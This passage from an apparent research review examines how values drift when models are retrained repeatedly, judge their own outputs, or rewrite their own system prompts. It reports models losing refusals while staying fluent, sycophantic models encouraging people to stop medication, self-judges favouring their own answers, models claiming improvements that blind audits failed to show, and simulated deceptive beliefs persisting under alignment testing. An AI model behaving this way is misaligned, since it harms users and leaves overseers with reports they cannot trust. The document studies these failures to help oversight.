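Roe and colleagues found that models usually became less coherent as their traits were amplified. One superstitiously optimistic model reached nearly the maximum score for its trait while producing little except lucky emojis. Models with amplified hopelessness apologised in loops or repeated the prompt. A misaligned model trained on documents remained roughly grammatical, but its statements became short and repetitive. The researchers regard this loss of coherence as a natural safeguard, because developers would notice that such a model was broken and wouldn't release it.

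Preference training partly avoided the trade-off. The judge's coherence scores mostly stayed high while the traits grew, and the models' answers at first became more varied. Sentences had become much shorter by the fourth cycle, though, so anyone tracking sentence length would still have had a warning. Coherence fell sharply in some runs that combined a large dataset with a weak penalty for moving away from the reference, and in runs with high learning rates.

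Sycophancy is a more worrying exception, and the closest to the candour example. In the few chat runs where it grew, the models began using stock phrases of praise and encouraged people who planned to stop their medication or run up debts, but they stayed fluent. Overseers who checked only whether the answers read well might have approved these models. A model that has slowly stopped disagreeing with people may even seem more pleasant to talk to.

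In the experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, models lost most of their refusals before they became incoherent. The models they reported complied with most harmful requests but did as well as before on school mathematics and on following precise instructions. Models they trained for longer did break down, for instance by echoing the cue, as models trained repeatedly on their own output often do, but this happened too late to serve as a warning. Because they excluded broken models from selection, the two effects look more separate than they would in an unfiltered sample. That exclusion can't explain why some models stayed fluent after losing most of their refusals.

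### Why the results differ

The results conflict less when we group them by condition. The self-distillation results below come from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, and the rest come from Roe and colleagues.

| Training method | Weights | What the model learned from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Reset | The latest model's text | Traits mostly faded or held |
| Imitation | Carried forward | The latest model's text | Much the same |
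| Preference pairs | Reset | The latest model's answers, ranked above the original's | Traits mostly held |
| Preference pairs | Carried forward | The latest model's answers, ranked above the original's | Most traits grew |
| Self-distillation | Carried forward | The original model with a harmless cue | Refusals held |
| Self-distillation | Carried forward | The latest model with a harmless cue | Refusals eroded |
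| Self-distillation | Reset | The latest model with a harmless cue | Not tested |

Errors grew reliably only when each round started from the previous round's weights and pushed the model beyond its current behavior. Imitation has no such push, since a perfect copy of the last model would leave the trait unchanged. In preference training the push comes from the contrast between newer and older answers, and in self-distillation it comes from the cue. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues froze the teacher, the cue remained but could move the model only as far as one fixed target.

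The experiments directly support parts of this account. For preference training, Roe and colleagues showed that resets remove most of the growth, although their resets also kept the reference model fixed. Their imitation runs without resets and the frozen-teacher runs both show that a model can keep its weights from round to round without drifting far. But nobody has shown that resets would protect refusals in self-distillation. Each self-distillation round is a single update on a single answer, so resetting after every round would leave almost no training. A fair test would need longer rounds, each starting from the original weights with the latest model as teacher.

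The difference in round length may matter. Roe and colleagues trained each model on dozens or hundreds of examples before it produced the next batch. The most compliant versions of Phi-4 and Qwen3 came after about 80 and 120 single updates, respectively, each of which changed the teacher. Frequent small rounds give a consistent bias more chances to repeat, and nobody checks the model between them. This is a conjecture, since neither team varied the length of a round while holding total training constant.

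The two teams also asked different questions. Roe and colleagues planted a new trait and tested whether it grew, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether an existing habit survived. Refusing may be unusually easy to lose if it depends on a few opening tokens, whereas misanthropy has to show throughout an answer. Testing this would require planting a trait and tracking refusals in the same models under the same training, which nobody has done. The headline numbers aren't comparable either, because the 12 runs in 270 are a frequency across many settings, while the 94 and 97 per cent are peak scores from settings that worked.

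Other experiments suggest that the trait does matter. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied methods that train a model to give similar outputs to related inputs, using its own outputs in place of human labels. They applied seven of these methods to 108 models deliberately given various kinds of bad behaviour. The training generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how developers score a task) and emergent misalignment, but it increased sycophancy, which is related to the error that matters most in the candour example.

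The starting level can also matter. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained a fresh base model in each of 20 generations on a growing pool of tweets, some by US senators and some by earlier models. When the senators' tweets were strongly left-wing or right-wing, the generated tweets' political lean weakened over the generations. A moderate left-wing lean grew, and a moderate right-wing lean became a left-wing one. A pull towards the same point in every chain, somewhat left of centre, could explain all four results.

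This was reset training, so resets don't guarantee that a trait stays where it was. Returning to the original weights also restores their leanings, which affect the data again in every generation. In the earlier equation, that would be a bias that repair limits, so the error settles at a nonzero value. The effect of a reset between revision rounds would then depend on whether the original model's habits agree with what the overseers have since approved. If the original model was reluctant to contradict people and the overseers have approved more disagreement, every reset will push the model back toward that reluctance.

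### No proposal, approval or attempt at repair

In the studies by Roe and colleagues and by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the models never proposed a change to their own values, and nobody read or approved one. The text passed between cycles was advice to strangers, documents or replies to harmful requests. Roe and colleagues measured growth from the seed model, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured compliance against the original model, so neither study had an approved target that moved.

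We can still translate some of the results. "Excellent" contains no request for change, so if overseers had approved training on it, the approved revision would have been zero and the entire loss of refusals would have been residual. "Do not help with my request" does specify a behaviour, and the models kept refusing. Developers may therefore be able to protect a disposition by including it explicitly in every round, whatever else they are revising. In the candour example, each batch of training data would contain some firm disagreement. But developers would need to know in advance which dispositions were at risk, and a cue about owls doesn't indicate that refusals are.

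No model in either study tried to correct itself, so the results neither confirm nor refute Christiano's argument for self-repair. Nobody told the models that anyone wanted their refusals or original temperament preserved, showed them their earlier answers, or asked them whether anything had changed. The experiments measure how much error builds up without repair, which is what a repair process would have to overcome. The buildup is usually small when a model learns by imitation from plenty of data, but it can be large when training uses preference pairs or a teacher that changes during training.

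Either team could add the missing step with little extra work. Every few updates, they could show the current model some of its answers beside the original model's answers to the same prompts and ask it to propose a correction. They would then train one copy with the correction and another without it. If the corrected copy kept its refusals, the team could repeat the test without showing the original model's answers, so that the current model had to detect the change on its own. It would then be judging its answers with weights that the earlier updates had altered.

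## Repeated rounds in which a judge chooses the training data

In the experiments on repeated training, models learned from whatever they or a teacher produced, or from pairs that a fixed rule had ranked. When a judge must approve the training data, the model first offers several candidates, which may be answers to users or drafts of a new principle. Developers then train the next model on the candidates the judge keeps. Animal breeders select in a similar way when they let only their best animals reproduce, and the equations biologists use for breeding also describe how a judge's choices change a model.

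### Selection and transmission

The Price equation splits any change in the average of a trait into two parts. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in a form equivalent to this:

change in average = covariance of w and z + average of (w × Δz)

Here z is a parent's score on the trait, w is its number of offspring divided by the average number per parent, and Δz is its offspring's average score minus its own. The covariance measures selection, the extent to which parents with higher scores leave more offspring. The other term measures transmission, any systematic difference between parents' scores and those of their offspring.

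Suppose the candour model writes six answers to a mistaken user. They score 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 for readiness to disagree, an average of 4. A judge looking for clear writing keeps the 3 and one of the 4s, which average 3.5, so selection has changed the trait by −0.5. If the next model, trained on those two answers, averages 3.7, transmission has changed it by +0.2, and the total change is −0.3. The whole change is residual because nobody approved less disagreement.

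Gardner stresses that the equation is true by definition and cannot be used on its own to make predictions. A prediction also needs an assumption about transmission. In the breeder's equation, the assumption is that the response to selection equals the selection differential times the heritability. The selection differential is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of all candidates, and the heritability is the share of that difference that the offspring inherit. In the example, the differential is −0.5 and the response is −0.3, so the heritability is 0.6.

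This prediction can fail if the trait isn't what made some parents more successful. Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘algebra of evolution’*, studied superb fairy-wrens over 26 breeding seasons. Heavier nestlings were more likely to survive, but the researchers found no evidence that the genes for weight were also associated with survival. Conditions that varied within and between years seem to have affected both weight and survival, so the survival of heavy nestlings wouldn't make the next generation heavier. Hajduk and colleagues think the equation's assumptions are more plausible for artificial selection, where the breeder's choice determines which parents succeed. A judge is like a breeder in this respect, but it can still unintentionally change a trait that tends to accompany the one it is choosing for, as hesitation accompanied clear writing in the example.

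### Spread times agreement

A judge can shift a trait only if the candidates differ in it and the judge's preferences are related to those differences. Call the standard deviation of the candidates' scores the spread, and the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences the agreement. The expected shift is then roughly:

shift = spread × agreement

With a spread of 0.3 and an agreement of 0.5, the shift is 0.15. A trait that averaged 0.40 among the candidates would average 0.55 among those the judge kept. It would also average 0.55 in the next model if training reproduced the kept candidates faithfully. If either the spread or the agreement is zero, the judge has no systematic effect on the trait, however strict it is about other things.

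The rule leaves out a factor for how strict the selection is. If scores follow a bell curve, the best two of six candidates average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, so the factor is close to one and can be ignored. The best of a hundred averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the same judge would shift the trait by about 0.38. Developers who generate many drafts and keep only the highest-scoring one therefore amplify the judge's incidental preferences along with the intended ones.

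Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove that when models are retrained only on outputs that someone has selected, the average reward (in an exponential form) rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the reward's variance. The variance eventually disappears, and the model produces only the highest-rated kinds of output that the original model could produce. The theorem assumes that each new model learns the selected outputs perfectly.

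They also show that when the judge chooses from a very large number of candidates, *t* rounds of selection have the same effect as a single round of preference training from the original model with a penalty of 1/*t* for moving away from it. Ten rounds are therefore equivalent to training with a tenth of the penalty that corresponds to one round. Mixing in real data every round keeps the distance from the original distribution bounded. In their experiments with images, selection amplified the biases of the reward model that made the choices.

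### A test on two small models

In July 2026, a participant in a BlueDot programme posted a project on value dynamics that tested the rule on language models. The five-week project has not been peer reviewed. The researcher finetuned Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B to seek risk or to write insecure code. In each round, a model wrote six answers to every prompt. A judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it preferred, and the researcher then finetuned the model on those answers. Between rounds, the researcher measured the trait on separate prompts.

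For risk-seeking, the score was the share of answers in which the model chose the riskier gamble. For insecure code, the original model scored, from 0 to 1, the trained model's answers to three questions about its own coding habits. This score measures how a model describes its code, which may differ from the code it writes.

The simplest prediction was that the next model's score would equal the average score of the kept answers, which assumes a heritability of one. Over 340 rounds, this prediction was off by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.128 for a prediction of no change. The improvement was modest because the trait didn't move far in many rounds. Spread times agreement accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in the difference between the kept answers and the full set. But the agreement came from the judge's scores in the same round, so this result mostly confirms the arithmetic.

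In a harder test, the researcher forecast whole runs using only measurements from the first round. The average error for the final values was 0.118, compared with 0.431 when assuming no change. The forecasts were nearly as accurate four rounds ahead as one round ahead. However, assuming no change is a weak baseline in runs where selection moves the trait a long way. A better baseline would have been to guess that each trait goes to whichever extreme its first round points towards. Most of the movement came in the early rounds, and then the values levelled off.

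With random errors added, the model produced simulated runs that changed direction about as often as the real ones (1.22 times per run, compared with 1.20) and ended about as far apart. This agreement is partly built in, because the researcher based the size of the random errors on the errors in the real data.

In one set of runs that differed only in their random seeds, the trait rose in some and fell in others. How strongly the judge favours the trait depends on which candidates it is given, and each round of training changes them. A small early difference in the candidates can therefore change what the judge favours later. *PromptOps* (2026) describes the same problem in deployed systems, where a judge that hasn't changed can still come to agree less with the human policy it is meant to apply because the cases have changed. Overseers who measured a judge's preferences only at the start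 could be wrong about them a few rounds later.

The project also tried two interventions, each in a single experiment. In one, the candidates had become so alike that the trait had stopped moving. Adding answers from the original model restored the spread and let the judge move the trait again. In the other, the researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answer. This made the agreement −1 and reversed a run that had climbed almost to the top of the scale.

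Some independent support comes from ordinary preference training. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that safety-related values in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct rose during supervised finetuning and fell during preference training. They could predict which values would change most from the preference data, without training a model, with a rank correlation of 0.741. Overseers may therefore be able to check a judge's choices for side effects before training on them.

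### Judges that favour their own answers

The easiest judge to find for a model's drafts is the model itself or a later model derived from it. Many models rate their own answers too highly, but some rate them too low. *UDA* (2025) compares models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts, and reports biases from −38 to +90 per cent.

A judge that prefers its own answer may be right, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) counts the cases where the judge's answer was worse separately from those where it was better. For example, a judge's own answer might be better in 60 of 100 comparisons. If the judge rejects its answer in 12 of those 60 and prefers it in 12 of the other 40, the errors cancel and its average bias is zero, even though it preferred its own answer in 30 per cent of the cases where that answer was worse.

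Another method is to compare the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank other judges give the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this for medical answers, and every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did. Even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1 per cent of judgments, ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did. Removing the scoring rubric didn't weaken the preference, but telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced it.

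Replacing the model with a close relative may not help. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies judges that never score their own outputs, and cites earlier findings that judges favour models that are from the same family or behave similarly. A descendant of the candour model would usually fit both descriptions. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* can't show whether relatives share the preference, because its figures for each family include the model that wrote the answer.

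A judge's general preference for its own work would often make no difference in a selection loop. If the candour model wrote all six candidates, each gets the same bonus, so their ranking doesn't change. The bonus matters when the candidates have different authors, for instance when the judge compares an overseer's wording with its own, or a new version's answers with the old version's. Roe and colleagues' rule was an extreme case of this, because it always preferred the latest model's answer to the original's.

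A preference for familiar wording can matter even when one model wrote every candidate. *Who Judges Matters* also cites work that connects self-preference with how predictable a text is to the judge. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a form of training that rewards only predictability, scoring each answer by the logarithm of its probability under the current model. Suppose a model hedges in 70 per cent of its answers, and each round multiplies the probabilities of hedging and not hedging by the judge's own probabilities for them, then rescales. If the current model is the judge, the share of hedged answers rises to 84, 97 and 99.9 per cent over three rounds. If the original model judges every round, the share rises to 84, 93 and 97 per cent. In both cases the more common habit displaces the less common one, whether or not it is better, but this happens faster when the judge is updated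 each round.

### Whether the judge's standards move with the model

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) used a model with 4.5 billion effective parameters as both author and judge of moral arguments. For each prompt, based on a dilemma from a classic novel, the model wrote eight arguments and compared every pair in both orders. Winning arguments earned a higher reward. The author and judge shared weights, so every update changed both.

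The model's style moved towards what the judge rewarded. Of the features that changed consistently and had a clear association with reward, 82 per cent shifted in the rewarded direction. The use of words such as "must" and "should", which the judge rewarded most, increased by about one standard deviation. A few features, such as bullet points, became more common even though they were associated with slightly lower reward, so selection wasn't the only cause of change.

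The judge kept its standards but became less consistent. On pairs of human-rated arguments that it could decide both before and after training, it picked the one people preferred 82.4 per cent of the time before training and 82.2 per cent afterwards. But it left 47.3 per cent of all pairs undecided, up from 33.5 per cent, mostly because its preference depended on which argument it read first. Since the training treats undecided pairs as ties, a judge like this gives weaker guidance in later rounds. The team tested the judge only on arguments written by people, so its standards for its own arguments could have changed more.

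The model's arguments improved with training, but its judgement did not. It became more decisive, and reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on ambiguous dilemmas half as often. Yet it sided with the person telling the story about as often as before, accepted a user's framing more often (7.5 per cent of posts, up from 5.2) and identified the moral of fables less accurately. If the researchers had tested only for consistency, the training would have looked like a success. They ran each version of the experiment only once and never trained against a fixed judge, so they can't say whether the change in style came from self-judging or from rewarding arguments in general.

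The same experiment showed that comparing candidates only with one another can miss a change they all share. Answers grew from 780 to 1,078 words on average, although a length penalty had removed the reward for longer ones. The penalty compared each answer only with the others in its group, so it didn't prevent the whole group from getting longer. In the same way, a judge who only ranks the candour model's drafts won't notice if all of them are a little too hesitant.

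A model can also become a better judge as it trains. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), models judged individual steps of their own mathematical reasoning. Over several rounds, their accuracy as judges rose, dipped very slightly and rose again. The first rise came from training on examples of judging. A judge of mathematics can learn from correct answers, which overseers of a model's values mostly don't have.

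Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, built a case where the judge's error can be measured exactly. A small network wrote sequences of four symbols, and each of the 4,096 possible sequences had a fixed true quality. Another small network judged the sequences and was updated on the writer's outputs. True quality improved in the first round and then mostly stalled, while the judge's scores kept rising and their correlation with true quality fell to 0.45. Updating the judge only once for every ten updates of the writer kept the correlation at 0.67 and raised the final quality from 1.59 to 1.91. A judge that never changed kept a correlation of 0.72 but reached a quality of only 1.61, so accurate standards alone weren't enough. The experiment used no language models and shows only that this failure can happen.

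Another option is to limit what the self-judge can decide. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a coding model rank only its failed attempts at a task, and capped the resulting rewards so that no failed attempt could score above one that passed the tests. After 400 training steps, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 34.7 per cent of a standard set of software problems, compared with 32.1 per cent when it learned from the tests alone. Random rewards of the same size didn't reproduce the gain. The method relies on tests to decide which attempts succeed, so before it could be applied to candour, somebody would have to write tests for when a model ought to disagree.

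### Slight preferences in approval

When overseers choose among drafts, they select for any trait that goes with their choices, even if they aren't thinking about it. Suppose half of the candour model's sample answers contradict a mistaken user, and the overseers slightly prefer those that don't, so that the agreement between contradicting the user and their preferences is −0.1. Readiness to disagree then accounts for only 1 per cent of the variation in their preferences. The spread of a yes-or-no trait is √(p(1−p)), where p is here the share of answers that contradict the user. It starts at 0.5, so the share falls by five percentage points in the first round. If each new model reproduces the kept answers, the share is about 26 per cent after five rounds, 7 per cent after ten and zero after fourteen.

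In the earlier equation, this preference acts as a bias b, with no repair to offset it. The bias is largest when the candidates are evenly divided and is zero when they are all alike. Change then stops because the judge has no differences to select on, and this stability could be mistaken for successful correction. Adding more varied drafts would restart the change, in whichever direction the judge then favoured.

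If the overseers have no preference either way, only chance changes how common the trait is. When they keep 100 answers a round, the share typically moves about 15 percentage points over ten rounds, and is equally likely to rise or fall. Keeping 1,000 reduces that to about 5 points. The slight preference moves the share by 43 points over the same ten rounds, and keeping more answers doesn't reduce this.

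A bad trait can take over even when the judge mostly favours the right thing. Eicher (2026) simulated repeated alignment testing as a form of selection. Even when test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with true value, deceptive beliefs could become permanent, though which beliefs did so varied. Only a combination of better evaluators, adaptive tests and fresh variation among the models significantly reduced deception while maintaining alignment. The outcome is worse if the judge's choices correlate negatively with what people want. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) analyses this case and identifies it as a vulnerability of repeated retraining.

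Overseers can look for an unintended preference before they train the model. They would score both the kept and the rejected drafts for traits they didn't mean to change, then calculate the agreement for each trait. They would need about 400 drafts to distinguish an agreement of 0.1 from zero by two standard errors. A model that judges thousands of sample answers provides enough in one round, but people who choose among five or six wordings of a principle would need about 70 rounds.

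## Models that rewrite their own written principles

None of the models in those experiments drafted a change to its own principles. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models the tools to revise theirs. The principles were in the system prompt, a text that a chatbot reads before every conversation. This prompt was empty at the start of each run. The model drafted a prompt, held test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft, and noted the results. It could then adopt the draft, discard it, or end the run by declaring that no further change would help. If it adopted the draft, it left a message explaining the change, and the next round began from the new prompt.

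Stroganov used three instructions. One set no goal, one asked the model to make itself happier, and one asked it to make a better version of itself and let it decide what "better" meant. All three allowed the model to stop whenever it chose. Stroganov ran each instruction three times on each model, for a total of 54 runs. Most runs that the model didn't stop ended after 20 versions, but Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101.

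In this study, the model's weights never changed, so only text passed between rounds, as in reset training. The model approved its own proposals, no one else had to approve them, and whatever it adopted became the prompt word for word. If the model's own approval counts, the text has no residual and no drift, however far it moves. The study is therefore evidence about how an approved target moves when the same model proposes and approves the changes.

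### Which models stopped

| Model | Runs that stopped | Drafts rejected | Test conversations per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 71.6% | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68.2% | 18.4 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18.1% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 15.8% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 43.8% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 3.6% | 2.8 |

The Claude models usually stopped within three versions. GPT-4o stopped in 11 per cent of its runs, and in one long run it was still revising at version 101, when Stroganov ended the run. The instruction made a large difference for some models. Grok-4 always stopped when it was given no goal or told to pursue happiness, but never when told to pursue improvement. Across all six models, 15 of 18 runs stopped with no goal, 9 of 18 with the happiness instruction and 7 of 18 with the improvement instruction.

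Models' willingness to reject their own drafts doesn't clearly explain why some stop revising. Any drafts from the round in which a model decides to stop count as rejected, so the rejection and stopping figures partly measure the same thing. Gemini 3 Pro also rejected far more drafts than Grok-4 but stopped less often. Testing habits don't clearly explain it either. GPT-4o never put the same question to two versions of its prompt within a round, which fits its failure to stop, but Grok-4 reused questions from earlier rounds more than any other model and still never stopped when asked to improve. With six models and three runs per instruction, the contrast between the Claude models and GPT-4o is more reliable than any explanation of it.

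The models that kept revising did so in different ways. Between versions 49 and 50 of its long run, GPT-4o kept the same eight sections, replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" with "Dynamic", and called the result a "remarkable evolution". Grok-4 once added the words "health literacy" to a list and called this a genuine step forward. Gemini 3 Pro, when asked to become happier, invented a series of characters who each found fault with the one before. The Gardener replaced the Weaver because a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow, and the Resonator replaced the Gardener because tending a garden felt like a burden. In one run the Gardener, or a close variant, came back three times. Repeated revisions can therefore return to something close to an earlier version, which the simple equation for error doesn't allow for when *a* is positive.

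Self-correction worked on a small scale in one of Claude Opus 4.5's tests. Opus asked the copy with the draft prompt what it would change, and the copy answered that the word "sycophancy" appeared too often. Opus pointed out that the word wasn't in the prompt, and the copy admitted that it had made up the criticism. Opus could catch this mistake because it could check the claim against the prompt. It is much harder to catch a model that misdescribes the dispositions in its weights, because there is no comparable text to check.

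### A reason for every revision

The models gave reasons for the versions they adopted, and someone who read only those reasons would have seen steady progress. To test whether the changes had any effect, Stroganov ran a blind audit of the improvement runs. For each sampled revision, he took a question the model had used to test it and generated two new answers, one with the old prompt and one with the new. The same model, working under the old prompt, then chose the better answer without knowing which was which. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a verdict counted only if it was the same both times. Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available, so the audit covers five models and 76 comparisons.

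The model's first prompt replaced an empty one, so that comparison tests whether having a self-written prompt is better than having none. Later comparisons test one version against the next. Each cell gives the number of times the new version was better, worse or indistinguishable:

| Model | First version | Later versions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5, 0, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 7, 1, 2 |
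| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 4, 3, 1 |
| Grok-4 | 0, 1, 0 | 4, 3, 12 | 4, 4, 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0, 2, 0 | 3, 6, 7 | 3, 8, 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 19 | 0, 0, 20 |

GPT-4o couldn't reliably tell any of its 20 sampled revisions from the previous version. GPT-5.1's revisions lost 8 comparisons and won 3, mostly because its prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400 and its answers became wordier and less concrete. The Claude models did better, but nearly all their wins came from the first version. They made so few later changes that the audit can hardly assess them.

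If GPT-5.1's revisions had been equally likely to help and to harm, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 about 23 per cent of the time, so the evidence that it was getting worse is suggestive at most. GPT-4o's result is more striking, but it partly reflects how GPT-4o judges. A judge guessing at random would repeat its verdict in about half of the comparisons, but GPT-4o reversed its verdict in all 20, which means that it was choosing by position. The answers may have been equally good, or the difference may have been too small to overcome this bias, in which case a different judge might have detected it.

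The audit also compared each version only with its neighbour. Even if a judge can't detect a change in any of twenty steps, small changes could add up, so version 96 may not behave like version 1. In one of GPT-4o's happiness runs, the text changed greatly even though GPT-4o endorsed every step. An early version explained that an AI doesn't have emotions as people do. By version 10 the prompt no longer mentioned AI, and the last version began "In the boundless dance of existence, I find deep joy".

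A model can approve a hundred changes that make no detectable difference, and part of the reason seems to be that it doesn't consider luck. The same prompt can produce a better or worse answer each time, so one good answer from a new version is weak evidence that the version is better. Stroganov searched 631 notes and explanations from the improvement runs for any sign that a model had considered this, and found none. No model repeated a test to see whether the result would hold. If a revision does nothing and the model compares one answer from each version, the new version will look better about half the time, so a model looking for progress will see many apparent improvements.

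In revision rounds, overseers would read these explanations. They could easily reject "Unbounded Empathy", but a proposal to make the candour model "more thoughtfully candid" might get through because it sounds harmless and comes with supporting evidence. Developers would then retrain the model to make an empty change, and the training would add its own residual error. With the invented bias of 0.02 a round and no repair, a hundred such revisions would add two points of error without improving anything. A model that stopped proposing changes when it had no useful ones left would avoid most of these revisions.

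### What survived in the text

Whether the models' stated values were stable depends on how we count them. Stroganov used a language model to split the first and last prompts of the runs into single statements and name the value each one expressed. By this method, clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model. Helpfulness appeared in most runs of every model except GPT-4o, where it appeared in four of nine. The shared values were already present in the first version, and GPT-4o still used the same vocabulary after more than a hundred versions.

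To follow the prompts between those endpoints, Stroganov searched every version for groups of related words, such as "truth" and "sincere" for honesty, or "unsure" and "humble" for uncertainty. In 22 of the 54 runs, at least one of four core values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) was present in one version and missing from the next. The Claude models lost values by shortening the prompt. In one happiness run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut a 269-word prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o lost values by rewriting the prompt, and often added other values in the same round.

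The word search is crude and can err in both directions. It matches parts of words, so "harmony" counts as a mention of safety because it contains "harm". One of Grok-4's final prompts, which describes an AI of "serene joy and resilient harmony", would pass on that basis alone. A model may also still have a disposition that its prompt no longer mentions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had learned to be helpful long before it wrote its eight-word prompt, and it reported no loss of ability in its own tests of that prompt.

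Averaged over the models, 99 per cent of prompts mentioned the user when the instruction was to improve, but only 31 per cent did when it was to become happier. For the Claude models, Grok-4 and GPT-4o, the share fell below 10 per cent. The prompts still mentioned honesty and curiosity, but they often left out the user those values were supposed to serve. References to people in general, which were rarer to begin with, didn't fall in the same way. Overseers who checked the candour model's principles only for the word "honest" could have missed a change in whom it was supposed to be honest with.

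Corrigibility is harder to assess from these measurements because none of the 14 groups of words concerns accepting or assisting correction. Stroganov searched the 134 prompts from runs without a goal for phrases such as "resist shutdown" and "without their knowledge" and found none. Every use of "harm" in those prompts was about avoiding or refusing it. This is mildly reassuring about what models write when they aren't given a goal. But a model can, like the candour model, be slow to report its faults without writing that it opposes correction.

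A core of values might survive a hundred rewrites because the same weights wrote every version. Stroganov asked five of the models to describe their values with no system prompt and found that each model's final prompts were closer to its own description than to any other model's, though some of the margins were small. Final prompts by the same model also shared more value groups than final prompts by different models, with an average overlap of 0.59 compared with 0.48, on a scale from 0 (no groups in common) to 1 (identical sets of groups).

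So the weights seem to pull the text back towards the same few values. In carried-forward training, the weights would change too. If training had made the candour model reluctant to disagree, its principles would be pulled towards the values of that changed model, and nothing in Stroganov's experiment suggests that the text would return to what the original model would have written. The study trained no models, so it can't show whether values survive training. It also can't show much about behaviour, because the audit is its only behavioural measure and the models judged themselves.

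### Why a settled text can still be wrong

Text revision settles quickly when the task is narrow. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times each. They asked the model to make the writing clearer and more concise while preserving every claim, method and number. After each revision, they counted the character changes needed to turn the old version into the new one and divided by the length of the longer version.

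With randomness in the choice of words turned off, the first revision changed about 6 per cent of the text and the tenth changed 0.03 per cent. Every abstract reached a fixed point, meaning a version that GPT-5.5 returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. With the usual amount of randomness, the average change followed the curve

change = 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.007

where *t* is the number of earlier revisions. Since e^(−0.923) is about 0.4, each round made about 40 per cent as many edits as the last, apart from a floor of 0.7 per cent that never went away. Fixed points under these conditions weren't always final. GPT-5.5 returned 94 per cent of the abstracts unchanged at least once, but it left only 56 per cent unchanged in the last round.

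We also can't tell from the floor of 0.7 per cent change per round whether the text is still moving away from the original, because the floor measures only the distance between neighbouring versions. The model might add a comma in one round and remove it in the next, so that the changes cancel. But if it makes new changes in the same direction each time, they could alter up to 35 per cent of the text over 50 rounds.

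A fixed point is a text that a particular model, given particular instructions, would leave unchanged. Suppose the candour model has merged two of its principles and lost the clause about contradicting users. If the new sentence reads well, the model will leave it alone in every later round, and it can't restore the clause from the latest version. The document has converged, but it will stay just as far from the approved target unless someone checks an earlier copy.

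The final principles depend on both the starting point and the model making the revisions. A model that already hesitates to disagree will tend to settle on principles that suit that hesitancy, and it will settle on them as firmly as a better model settles on its own, so the error in its written principles levels off above zero.

Wu and colleagues checked whether the settled abstracts were better. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared three versions of ten abstracts and chose the tenth revision every time. It gave all three versions full marks for technical accuracy, so the revisions don't seem to have damaged the content. The conciseness score rose by only 0.3 points in the first revision, which made most of the edits, but by 0.8 points over the remaining nine, which changed little. A few well-chosen cuts could explain the larger later gain, but so could a bias in the judge toward GPT-5.5's finished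 style.

The judge can also check a rewritten abstract against the original, which states what the authors did. Revision rounds have no comparable written statement of the approved target.

*Can AI Learn Its Own Rules?* describes an attempt to revise a whole constitution until it settles. The post reports six revisions of a reconstructed Anthropic constitution. In each round, 13 evaluators with roles such as safety researcher and cultural anthropologist criticised its performance on the same 25 scenarios. None of them was satisfied at the start, and 11 were at the end. Because the revisions responded to the evaluators' criticism, their growing satisfaction shows that the text moved towards this panel's views, which we should expect if the process works at all. A panel that disliked being contradicted could be equally satisfied with a constitution that told the model never to contradict anyone.

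Some endpoints are obviously poor. *Models have some pretty funny attractor states* includes a conversation about gym grades that ended with both sides repeating that grades are local and that different gyms use different scales. The exchange would have stayed that way indefinitely, though nobody would call it the correct answer. Conversely, a set of principles might keep improving without ever settling, because its writers keep learning about new cases. Overseers who used convergence as their test would reject those principles in favour of a set that had stopped changing for a bad reason.

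### What models say they would change

An easier way to look for a tendency towards good values is to ask models what changes they would like. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?*, a post on LessWrong, reports the answers of 22 models from five companies, including the main models of late 2025. The models answered questions of the form "How much would you want to be modified to be more honest?" on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly want). There were two questions for each of 173 traits, one about having more of it and one about having less, and each was repeated five times, which gave about 1,700 answers per model. The author scored each trait for how well it fits an aligned AI, from −2 for "deceptive" to +2 for "honest", and calculated the correlation between these scores and the answers.

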